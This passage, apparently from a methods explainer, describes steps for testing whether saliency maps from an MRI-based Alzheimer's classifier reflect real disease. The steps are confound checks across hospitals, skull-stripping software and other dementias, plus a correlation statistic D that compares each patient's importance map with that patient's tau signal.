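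4. The team then looks for other reasons why the network might succeed. It measures accuracy within each hospital, repeats the predictions with different skull-stripping software, and tests the network on people with frontotemporal and vascular dementia. Accuracy near chance within hospitals would suggest that the network recognises the site, and predictions that change with the software would point to the outline of the brain. If the network labels most people with other dementias as Alzheimer's patients, the team can claim only that it detects atrophy. The map could be faithful in all three cases.

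5. Finally, the team compares each map with the same patient's tau. It divides the regional scores by their total, so that the network's confidence no longer matters, and subtracts the average patient's score from each region. It subtracts the average tau signal in the same way. For patient i, this leaves two lists, Rᵢ for importance and Tᵢ for tau, which describe how the patient differs from the typical one. The test statistic is

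   D = average of corr(Rᵢ, Tᵢ) − average of corr(Rᵢ, Tⱼ), with j ≠ i.

If the individual correlations have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for D with 150 patients is roughly ±0.05. Suppose D is 0.22, well above zero. A map that merely copied the patient's anatomy would also match tau to some extent, because tissue loss follows tau, so the team calculates D for the age networks too. If they reach 0.20, nearly all of the match comes from anatomy that any network's map would show, and the tau comparison adds almost nothing to the claim.

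A D near zero would be evidence against the map showing where each patient's own disease is. The map could still be faithful to the network if the network relies on the hippocampus in everyone, including patients whose tau is mostly in the parietal lobe. The tissue swap from step 3 can test this in those patients. If healthy hippocampal tissue lowers their predicted probability and healthy parietal tissue does not, the map correctly shows what the network relies on, but the network does not use the most affected part of their brains.
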